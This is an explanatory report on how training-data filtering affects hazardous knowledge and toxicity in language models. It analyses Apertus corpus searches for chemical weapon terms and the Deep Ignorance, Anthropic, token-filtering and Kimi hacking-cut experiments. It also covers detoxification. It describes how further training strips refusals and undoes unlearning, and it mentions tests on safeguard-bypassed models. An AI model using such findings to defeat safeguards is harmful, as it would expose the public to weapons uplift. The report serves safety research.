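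The developers didn't apply the filter to FineWeb-Edu. They considered it already filtered, because a classifier had selected it for educational content. They also exempted code and mathematics. FineWeb-Edu is the English text in the search described next, so that search compares German text that had lost its most toxic-looking 5% with English text that hadn't. This difference is far too small to produce a 44-fold gap, but it tends to widen it.

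### What the search found

In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the Apertus training data. The index covers the data for the first training stage: 4.8 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 3.6 trillion from FineWeb2, 0.2 trillion of program code, and small amounts of mathematics and books. The larger Apertus model trained on only about 5 trillion tokens in that stage, so its training may not have included some of the indexed pages.

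They searched for three lists. Weaponized Words is a multilingual dictionary of slurs, curses and discriminatory terms. The second is the list of obscene words behind C4's blocklist. The third consists of 17 chemical terms that the team chose by hand for their connection to weapons. The search ignores capitals and accents, and it finds a phrase only if its words appear in the right order. These are the results for the four languages in which the team used all three lists, in millions of matches:

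| Language | Weaponized Words | Obscene words | Chemical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,245.8 | 661.6 | 2.96 |
| German | 9.9 | 14.9 | 0.58 |
| French | 16.8 | 202.5 | 0.12 |
| Italian | 1.6 | 18.5 | 0.23 |

At face value, the German row suggests that technical knowledge is spread much more evenly than insults. A developer who replaced the English data with the German would lose about 98% or more of the obscene words, but only 80% of the chemical terms.

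The French row suggests the opposite. English has 3.3 times as many obscene words as French but 25 times as many chemical terms. It seems unlikely that dangerous knowledge is spread more evenly than obscene words between English and German but less evenly between English and French, so the word lists are a more likely explanation.

### Longer lists find more matches

Weaponized Words has 592 terms in English and 31 in German. The list of obscene words has 403 and 66. The chemical list has 17, which the team presumably translated one for one. Dividing the matches by the number of terms changes the comparison a lot:

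| English matches divided by German matches | Weaponized Words | Obscene words | Chemical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 126 | 44 | 5.1 |
| Per listed term | 6.6 | 7.3 | 5.1 |

Per term, the two kinds of content look almost the same. Comparing per term probably overcorrects, because the last few hundred words on a long list tend to be rarer than the first thirty. The real gap for offensive words should lie somewhere between the two rows. Measuring it would require searching for the same set of meanings in both languages.

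Many of the matches are also harmless. In several languages, the most frequent entries from Weaponized Words include the ordinary verbs for dying and killing, which appear in obituaries, history lessons and articles about garden pests. In English, "sex", "sexual" and "sexually" account for 251.9 million of the 661.6 million matches for obscene words. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues point out that developers can't remove such words everywhere without badly damaging a model.

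### Three French words

Three words, "con", "péter" and "bitte", account for 94% of the French matches for obscene words (189.6 million of 202.5 million). All three are vulgar in French, but "con" is also Spanish and Italian for "with", and "bitte" is German for "please". Because the search ignores accents, "péter" also matches the name Peter.

This would matter less if the team had searched only French pages, but the total of 202.5 million suggests it didn't. FineWeb2 has 332.6 million French documents, and the developers kept about a third of them, or 111 million, which is far below that total. Repeated copies in the training data could raise the number of French documents to perhaps 350 million, but more than half of them would then have to contain a word from the list, which is hard to believe of text selected by a quality filter.

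A more likely explanation is that the search also covered pages in other languages. A third of the Spanish and Italian documents in FineWeb2 is about 208 million, and nearly all of them would contain "con". Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a separate index for each language in their earlier project, but the later study lists a single large entry for high-quality text in European languages. The study doesn't state whether the team restricted each search to one language.

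Without the three words, French has about 12.9 million matches left, and English has 51 times as many, up from 3.3 times. That gap is larger than the 25-fold gap for chemical terms, so removing just these three words reverses the French result.

It is also unclear whether the figures count documents or individual word matches. The study describes them as documents that contain at least one listed term, but it also calls them hits. If the team added up separate counts for each word, a page with both "sex" and "sexual" would count twice. The English figures could well be documents. The team indexed about 10,300 English documents a second for 144 hours, or about 5.3 billion in total. The 1.25 billion matching documents would be 23% of that total, which is believable for a list that includes everyday words.

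### Chemical terms per billion tokens

Raw counts also depend on how much text there is in each language, and there is far more in English than in German. To correct for this, we need the number of German tokens in the index, which depends on whether we count duplicate text.

Penedo and colleagues recommend repeating some FineWeb2 documents, especially those from groups of copies that mostly passed their quality rules. The high-quality version used for Apertus repeats some documents up to eight times. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that about 68% of the documents in its European languages were exact copies. They built an index without the copies, but it is unclear whether the published counts come from it.

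The FineWeb2 part of the index has 3,557 billion tokens, including copies. German makes up 9.36% of FineWeb2's documents, so its share would be about 333 billion tokens. The estimate without copies uses a figure from *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, which lists 404.4 billion German tokens in a slightly later version of FineWeb2. A third of that is about 135 billion. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the filters kept similar shares of each language and that the selected documents have typical lengths.

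The same calculation for the other languages gives these rates of chemical terms:

| Language | Matches | Per billion tokens, with copies | Per billion tokens, without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 580,000 | 1,740 | 4,300 |
| Portuguese | 220,000 | 1,490 | 4,400 |
| Italian | 230,000 | 1,350 | 3,500 |
| Spanish | 220,000 | 700 | 1,900 |
| French | 120,000 | 460 | 1,200 |
| English | 2,960,000 | 615 | 615 |

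(The developers did not add copies to the English text, so it has only one rate.)

By this estimate, chemical terms are about three to seven times as common in German text as in English. Offensive words are more common in English, which has 3.5 to 9 times the German rate for Weaponized Words and 1.2 to 3 times the rate for obscene words. The amount of German text can't explain this contrast, because it scales all the German rates equally, but the contrast still depends on the length of the lists.

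The high German rate for chemical terms may also be partly an artefact. Many chemical names have the same spelling in neighbouring languages, so if the searches weren't restricted by language, the German count includes pages in other languages. Spanish and Portuguese have the same count, 220,000, although FineWeb2 has more than twice as much Spanish text, as might be expected if the same pages matched both lists. The English count is probably too low, because the list includes only one of the two accepted spellings of at least one common compound.

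The main problem is that the term counts mostly reflect how often pages discuss everyday chemistry. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report that a few widely known compounds with ordinary uses have exceptionally high counts, and that most mentions of them would have nothing to do with weapons. If German pages discuss everyday chemistry more than English ones do, the reason could be as simple as more product descriptions from manufacturers.

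### Rare terms outside English

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues looked separately at rare terms unmistakably connected to making chemical weapons. More worryingly, they found substantial numbers of these terms in languages other than English. They conclude that developers who want a safe model have to check its training data in every language.

This is better evidence than the totals, because a rare technical name has few innocent meanings, but it doesn't show that the pages contain instructions. The European Union's export rules, for example, name many controlled chemicals, and the EU publishes those rules in all its official languages. A page that reproduces such a list would match the search without explaining how to make anything. Someone would have to read the matching pages to find out, which is feasible for rare terms.

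Altemir Mariñas and colleagues reported counts instead of shares because, according to earlier research on text that models memorise, what a model retains depends on how often a piece of information occurs, not on its share of the corpus. By this reasoning, the counts should include copies, since the model trains on each of them.

Apertus provides some support for this. Its developers placed 10,672 passages from old books in the training data and later checked which ones the models could continue word for word. The 22 closest matches all came from works that appear many times elsewhere on the web, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. But the training method also matters. The developers used one that skips about one token in fifty to prevent memorisation, and with it even passages repeated 128 times mostly showed no sign of being memorised.

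Both results concern exact wording. A model can learn a procedure without memorising any particular page, and it's less clear that counts predict that kind of learning equally well. Shares still matter to a developer with a fixed training budget. Even by the lower estimate, German text would give the developer nearly three times as many matches as the same amount of English.

The study searched for chemical terms but not biological or cyber ones, so it covers only part of hazardous knowledge. Judging from Mendu and colleagues' audit, which sorted English web pages by intent, roughly a quarter of one percent of those pages promoted hacking. The Apertus index also has 235 billion tokens of program code, which is hard to assign to any country because an exploit works the same whether its comments are in German or English.

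### Why calm technical prose gets through

The five categories in Apertus's toxicity filter describe acts of violence and attitudes towards people. A page that explains a dangerous reaction in the style of a laboratory manual contains neither, and nor does the warning on a bottle of bleach, so both should get low toxicity scores.

The filter might even remove the less dangerous of two pages. It was trained on old passages with a lot of violence, so it could give a high score to a vivid account of a First World War gas attack that doesn't explain how to make the gas. A dry description of the manufacturing process would score far lower.

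The filter can catch hazardous knowledge when it comes with hateful language. An extremist manual that mixes instructions with slurs, for example, would probably end up in the top 5%, but the same instructions in a textbook would pass.

Educational and quality filters could make the problem worse, since they probably favour clear technical explanations. The English *FineWeb-HQ* dataset, which Apertus also used, contains documents selected by a classifier trained to find "structured and knowledge-rich" text. The developers chose text in German and other large languages in the same way.

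A stricter filter of this kind can raise the share of these pages more. Suppose that 100 pages out of a million describe a dangerous procedure in textbook style. If 80 are in the top 33% of all pages and 50 are in the top 10%, their share rises from 0.010% to 0.024% with the looser filter and to 0.050% with the stricter one. Apertus used the top 33% of this multilingual text for most of its training and the top 10% in the last two stages. If the filters favour such pages, the pages' share would have been highest in those last stages.

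The figures of 80 and 50 are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. A quality filter would also drop a badly spelled forum post with the same instructions. But the direction of the effect is consistent with FineWeb having a larger share of topical pages than raw Common Crawl. A collection such as German Commons may hold less modern technical knowledge, but because it includes so little scientific text, not because anyone screened it for hazards.

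Anyone can download Apertus and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Its developers therefore recognised that the training data matters, and wrote that they had to rely on the model's inability to give harmful answers. They tested this by hand on versions whose safeguards they had already bypassed. The models gave fragments of instructions for improvised weapons, but nothing that the testers judged more useful than other sources people can find quickly. That is reassuring about these models, but it doesn't show that the filtering was responsible, because the models may not have been capable enough to combine the fragments.

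The next version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026 and was trained on more technical text. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes 17 trillion tokens of text, with an emphasis on legal, medical and scientific material and a new collection of educational and technical PDF files. Among its measures for removing illegal content, the institute lists the toxicity classifier and the quality classifiers but no filter for weapons-related knowledge. It adds that the quality classifiers "further help to reduce problematic content". They probably do reduce spam and pornography, but they could increase the share of clear explanations of dangerous procedures.

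## Does removing hazardous text from training data remove the knowledge from the model?

Removing hazardous text from training data can remove much of the related factual knowledge from a model, at least in small models. In one experiment, filtering lowered a model's score on fill-in questions about biological threats from 36% to 24%, about the score expected from guessing. Filtering has reduced practical skills less. When the Chinese company Moonshot cut cyberattack material from the later training of a far larger model, its score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%. None of these experiments compares a national corpus with a global one, so they are only indirect evidence about German corpora.

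### Testing for dangerous knowledge with fairly harmless questions

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Each has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

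The questions test proxies, knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge but does little harm by itself. A test on real weapons recipes would have to contain the recipes, and anyone could read them, so Li and colleagues chose knowledge that is a precursor to something dangerous, a component of it, or close to it in subject. For the warning on the bleach bottle, a proxy question might be which cleaning products contain ammonia. One actual biology question is which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher would know.

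For biology, the public questions seem to be reasonably good proxies for more sensitive ones. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the team tried to erase the models' knowledge of the subject.

A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one that answers most of them may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. For this reason, Li and colleagues don't treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous.

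A high score can also come from test-taking tricks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They made two stricter versions of the test. The first keeps the 868 questions left after they dropped those that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone. The second has 1,076 fill-in questions. For each one, the software calculates how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable, so the model never sees the options side by side. Guessing still gets about 25% on both versions.

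### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mostly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several copies of one model from scratch on differently filtered data. Each copy has 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, an English corpus filtered from Common Crawl. The last 50 billion were used in a final stage called annealing and included more instructional and specialist text.

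The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of scientific terms, which O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract from papers on the biology behind the WMDP questions. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to a shorter web version of the study, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. A document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks, so 91.58% of the pretraining documents take almost no compute to filter.

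In the second stage, a classifier evaluates the content of the remaining documents. The team trained it on nearly 200,000 examples, mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, plus some web pages. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training the model.

The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Most of them were probably harmless. "Pathogen" is on the list, so the filter would drop a page about hand hygiene from the hospital in Kassel if its English version contained one other listed term. With the classifier at a lenient setting, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

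The filtered models still trained on 550 billion tokens because O'Brien and colleagues made up for the removed text by using some of the remaining documents twice.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

These are the scores for the unfiltered model and four filtered ones. "Both stages" means that the classifier could rescue documents that the blocklist had caught, so it removes less than the blocklist alone:

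| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

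Since guessing gets 25%, the useful measure is how much of the score above 25% the filter removed:

share lost = (unfiltered score − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − 25%)

The strictest filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the fill-in test. With the classifier added in annealing, the losses were 50% and 84%. The differences between the four filters are mostly too small to mean much, because luck alone can shift a score by a point or two on a test of around a thousand questions. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is far larger.

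The filtered models did better on multiple choice, probably because seeing the options helps. Ordinary biology is enough to rule out some wrong answers, and a few test-taking tricks may still work after the clean-up. The fill-in test is therefore the better measure of the models' knowledge.

The filters barely reduced general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and a small drop is expected because the exam includes virology and biology. The average score on the four general tests rose under three of the filters. Nearly all of the largest rise came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score went from 47% to 54%. Removing biology papers shouldn't improve that skill, so the jump may come from the changed mix of text or from chance differences between training runs. With variation this large, a small real loss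 could easily go unnoticed.

These were weak models even for 2025. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, so that there was some knowledge to remove, and used the rest of their budget for the filtering experiments.

### More training, and answers in the prompt

Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, either by teaching the model to refuse or by "unlearning", which alters the model so that it can no longer use that knowledge. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut one model's WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. But a few hundred steps of further training usually undo either kind of change.

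O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers that the filter targets. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards. These results make sense if the added safeguards only hide knowledge that a filtered model would have to learn from scratch.

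The researchers don't consider this a high barrier. The extra training used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original 550 billion, and anyone able to do that much could do more. They think finding enough good text on the subject would be harder. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets, which cover only fairly harmless proxies, cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject made it much harder for the models to use the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text used together.

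O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can look up the right text have less need of a model. This is more reassuring if the model only repeats its training text than if it can explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to teach models false information about biological threats, using rewritten versions of the papers. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If they are right, even the stricter tests partly measure familiarity with a field.

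### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the AI company Anthropic of a broader filter, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

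Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Chen and colleagues report the drop as a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. By the same measure, Deep Ignorance's two main filters removed 42% and 50% of the above-chance score in multiple choice, so the results are closer than they look in the raw scores.

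The experiment can't show much about the limits of filtering, because the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge to remove. On the biology questions, it scored well below the 46% you would get by picking the longest answer.

Chen and colleagues first tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best was the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harm, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that they had trained on examples came second, with 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small model. This combination slightly raised the WMDP score, and the small model worked better alone.

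Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. Jansen and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets, and these failed on web pages in much the same way. A count of "hazardous" documents in a corpus may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it, even if the classifier has excellent test scores.

### Filtering single tokens

Dangerous facts can also turn up in documents about something else, and models can learn from such stray text. In an early example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

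Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of educational web text that was also used to train Apertus. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

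A classifier labels each token as medical or not based on the surrounding text. In an article about a greenhouse that mentions food poisoning, it would ideally mark only the words about the illness. The training software then either shows the model the marked tokens without training it to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder.

Either way, the filter removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, while doing less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and one answered an open question by saying that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models did not get noticeably worse at unrelated subjects.

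Rathi and Radford also calculated that, with document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. With placeholders, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. The second figure is rough because it seems to rest on extending the trend well beyond their smallest model. Computing needs in their set-up grow with about the square of model size, so that model used about 1/870 as much computing power as the largest.

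The setback from filtering grew with model size, which is good evidence against the idea that larger models make filtering useless. The filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so a large filtered model can contain more medical knowledge than a small filtered one.

Narrow topics may be harder to remove than a whole field with its own vocabulary, such as medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of work on models that anyone can download, concludes that filtering out entire scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, but that filtering out niche scientific topics has not.

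### A hacking test with most of the skill left

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is about 400 times the size of the Deep Ignorance models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, but kept general programming data. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want it to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

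The comparison doesn't test filtering from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company made its cuts in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Any security text in K3's original pretraining data would therefore have affected the model.

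The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the model's choosing. It has three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
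| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model scored 48 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the 57-point gain it would have made without the cuts.

Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking skill to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then cut both. Most of the gain remained, so much of it probably came from general programming practice. The filter may also have missed some material, or the new training may have helped the model use things it had already learned as K3.

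Filtering understandably did less here than in Deep Ignorance. WMDP questions test knowledge of facts, and a model that has never seen the relevant fact can only guess. Moonshot's test supplies the code and a hint, so the model mostly needs to understand programs. A developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model for ordinary software work.

### Why a more capable model can regain the knowledge

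One reason is that filters miss some documents. Suppose 10,000 documents explain a fact and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 100 may be too few for a small model to learn the fact, but a model that needs fewer examples could learn it from them. If the developer also makes the corpus ten times larger, 1,000 such documents will remain. The token-filtering experiments found no sign that larger models overcome filtering this way, but they only tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats as an open question whether larger models that learn more efficiently need more thorough filtering.

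A model that reasons well may also work out a missing fact from harmless ones. Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. As AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* puts it, "you can't teach a model biology without brushing up against virology". The review also lists this as unresolved. Kimi K3.1 Pro is suggestive evidence, but a model can learn to find flaws in code it can read and test from general practice much more easily than it can learn how a particular virus behaves.

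Finally, a more capable model can make better use of what it reads. The Deep Ignorance models could answer a question when the prompt included the abstract. A stronger model with a search tool might find several papers, identify contradictions between them and fill in missing steps. O'Brien, the study's joint lead author, later warned that strict filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

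### What this means for a national corpus

All these experiments remove selected text and leave the rest of the training data mostly unchanged. Choosing a German corpus over an English one changes the language, subjects, age and filtering of the text at once, without anyone singling out the hazardous documents.

A German web corpus is therefore unlikely to work like a filter. In the Apertus data, German had about a fifth as many matches for chemical terms as English. If hazardous documents followed the same ratio, a fact that appears in 10,000 English documents would appear in 2,000 German ones. A filter that catches 99% would leave only 100 of the English documents. The terms also seem to be more common per token in German than in English.

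A curated collection could have a larger effect if it lacks a whole field. German Commons contains so little modern science that a model trained only on it would probably do badly on both WMDP and an ordinary biology exam. The collection is also less than a third the size of the Deep Ignorance training set, so a low WMDP score might just mean that the model was weak overall. O'Brien and colleagues could rule this out because their filtered models kept their general knowledge.

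A fair test would train two models of the same size on equal amounts of German text, one from a curated collection and the other from the German part of a global crawl. It would then evaluate both on a German translation of WMDP and on an ordinary biology exam. If the first model did worse on WMDP but about as well on the exam, the choice of corpus would have reduced hazardous knowledge specifically. Keeping both corpora in German also avoids the question of whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another.

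The researchers would also have to keep the later training the same. Kimi's hacking score rose by 48 points after its original pretraining, even with the cyberattack material removed. A developer who starts with German newspapers and court decisions but then adds programming tasks from around the world could still end up with a model that is good at hacking.

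## Does toxic text in training data make a model's output more toxic?

Yes, if the model has had no training beyond pretraining. In the main experiments, such models usually produced more toxic output when they had trained on more toxic text. But most people use models that have had further training, which can reduce toxicity far more than filtering the corpus does. In one experiment, models that had trained on some extremely toxic forum posts were less toxic after correction than models that had trained on none. The toxicity of a national corpus is therefore a poor predictor of how toxic a finished chatbot's output will be.

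### Filtering C4 at five cut-offs

To measure a model's toxicity, researchers usually prompt it with the beginning of a text and score what it writes next. Many use *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 English prompts, some toxic and some harmless.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the broadest early experiment on training data, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the age, sources or filtering of the text. To test toxicity filters, they took a version of C4 without its blocklist, scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, and dropped those above a cut-off. They tested the blocklist separately. They also tried an inverse filter, which drops the least toxic documents.

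| Training text | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Score on a hard hate speech test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 85.7 |
| No filter | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 84.2 |
| Cut-off 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 83.4 |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 83.9 |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 82.8 |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 81.9 |
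| Cut-off 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 75.6 |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 81.8 |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic output after harmless prompts, but it removed 39% of the corpus. Dropping only the worst 2% of documents made almost no difference. Much of the effect seems to come from moderately rude text, so counting the most extreme pages in a corpus may be of little use for predicting how toxic a model trained on it will be.

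With a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier removed 14% of documents and reduced toxicity about as much as the blocklist, which removed 21%. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output. A model trained on the filtered text may partly have learned to avoid whatever Perspective rates as toxic.

Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text. Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on labelled examples and tested it on four sets of hateful or offensive text. The strictest filter lowered the score on the hardest set from 84.2 to 75.6, but lowered the scores on the two easiest sets by less than two points. A company that wants a model to moderate forum comments might therefore prefer the unfiltered corpus, or even the inverse filter, which gave the best recognition scores.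 Strict filtering lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by about 3% on average, though this may be because it left less text to train on.

The size of the effect depends on the corpus. When Longpre and colleagues removed about 40% of The Pile in the same way, toxic output after toxic prompts fell only from 88.9% to 78.5%. They trained one model per setting, so chance also affects these figures to some extent.

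Quality filters made the models more toxic. That fits the earlier finding that such filters can raise the share of harmful text, but this increase can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also made the models more toxic.

One part of the study comes fairly close to comparing a crawl with a curated collection. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from The Pile. The model's toxicity fell by about 2% on average without the Common Crawl text, which made up 27% of the total, and by about 6% without the books, which made up only 7%. The books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that replacing web pages with books would make a model less toxic. The Pile's books include a lot of modern fiction, unlike the older books in German Commons.

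### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind WMDP, took the opposite approach in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points, and the team trained two models on each mixture. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, a loss of ordinary text can't explain the results.

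They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- **Prompting** adds an instruction to be respectful.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples of good answers.
- **Preference training** shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one.
- **Steering** finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes.

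The table compares models trained without 4chan posts and with 10% of them. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of texts about 13 demographic groups.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
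| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model clearly more toxic before correction, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic than the model that hadn't trained on them.

The strong steering results look better than they are, because steering also damages ordinary writing. With strong steering, perplexity on normal web text rose from about 14 to 25 for the 4chan model and from 13 to 18 for the other model. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the other model with strong steering, since both have a perplexity of 17 to 18. In that comparison, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3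 against 13.3).

The results after preference training are more convincing because the two models had almost the same perplexity, and the 4chan model was less than half as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

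entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. A model trained on little toxic text may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, so pushing against one also disturbs the other. In tiny models with four dimensions and 12 patterns to store, the entanglement of a rare pattern dropped sharply as the team added more examples of it.

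The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. When 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data, the classifiers' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. However, accuracy rose more for some heads, and steering acts on the 30 best heads.

When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the model trained without 4chan. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and advise developers to find it by experiment. GPT-4o labelled about 2% of the pages in C4, the supposedly clean text, as toxic, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on almost no toxic text.

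### Toxic continuations of web pages

These experiments used small models. Tests of larger, widely used models show how often the models write toxic text, but not how much of that toxicity comes from their training data.

Mendu and colleagues built HAVOC, a test made of 10,376 short passages from web pages they had audited. They cut each passage at the point most likely to lead to a toxic continuation. Six base models (models with no training after pretraining) from Google, Meta and Mistral then continued each passage for up to 200 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled the results.

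On average, 26.7% of the results were toxic. The rate was 76% after toxic prompts and 12% after prompts that were safe or merely topical. These averages imply that toxic prompts made up about 23% of all prompts and led to nearly two-thirds of the toxic results.

The 76% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o labelled the prompt and continuation together, so a bland continuation of a toxic prompt could still count as a failure. The 12% figure is more informative, though some of those cases are mild. In one, the prompt stated that microwave manufacturers have an interest in telling a positive story about their product. The model continued that they aren't interested in studying its negative effects on food and health, and GPT-4o labelled this toxic.

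The rates were similar across the six models, possibly because the models had trained on similar web text, or because any capable base model will continue a text in the style it started in. The decisive test would be to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, which Mendu and colleagues left for later work.

### One corpus before and after further training

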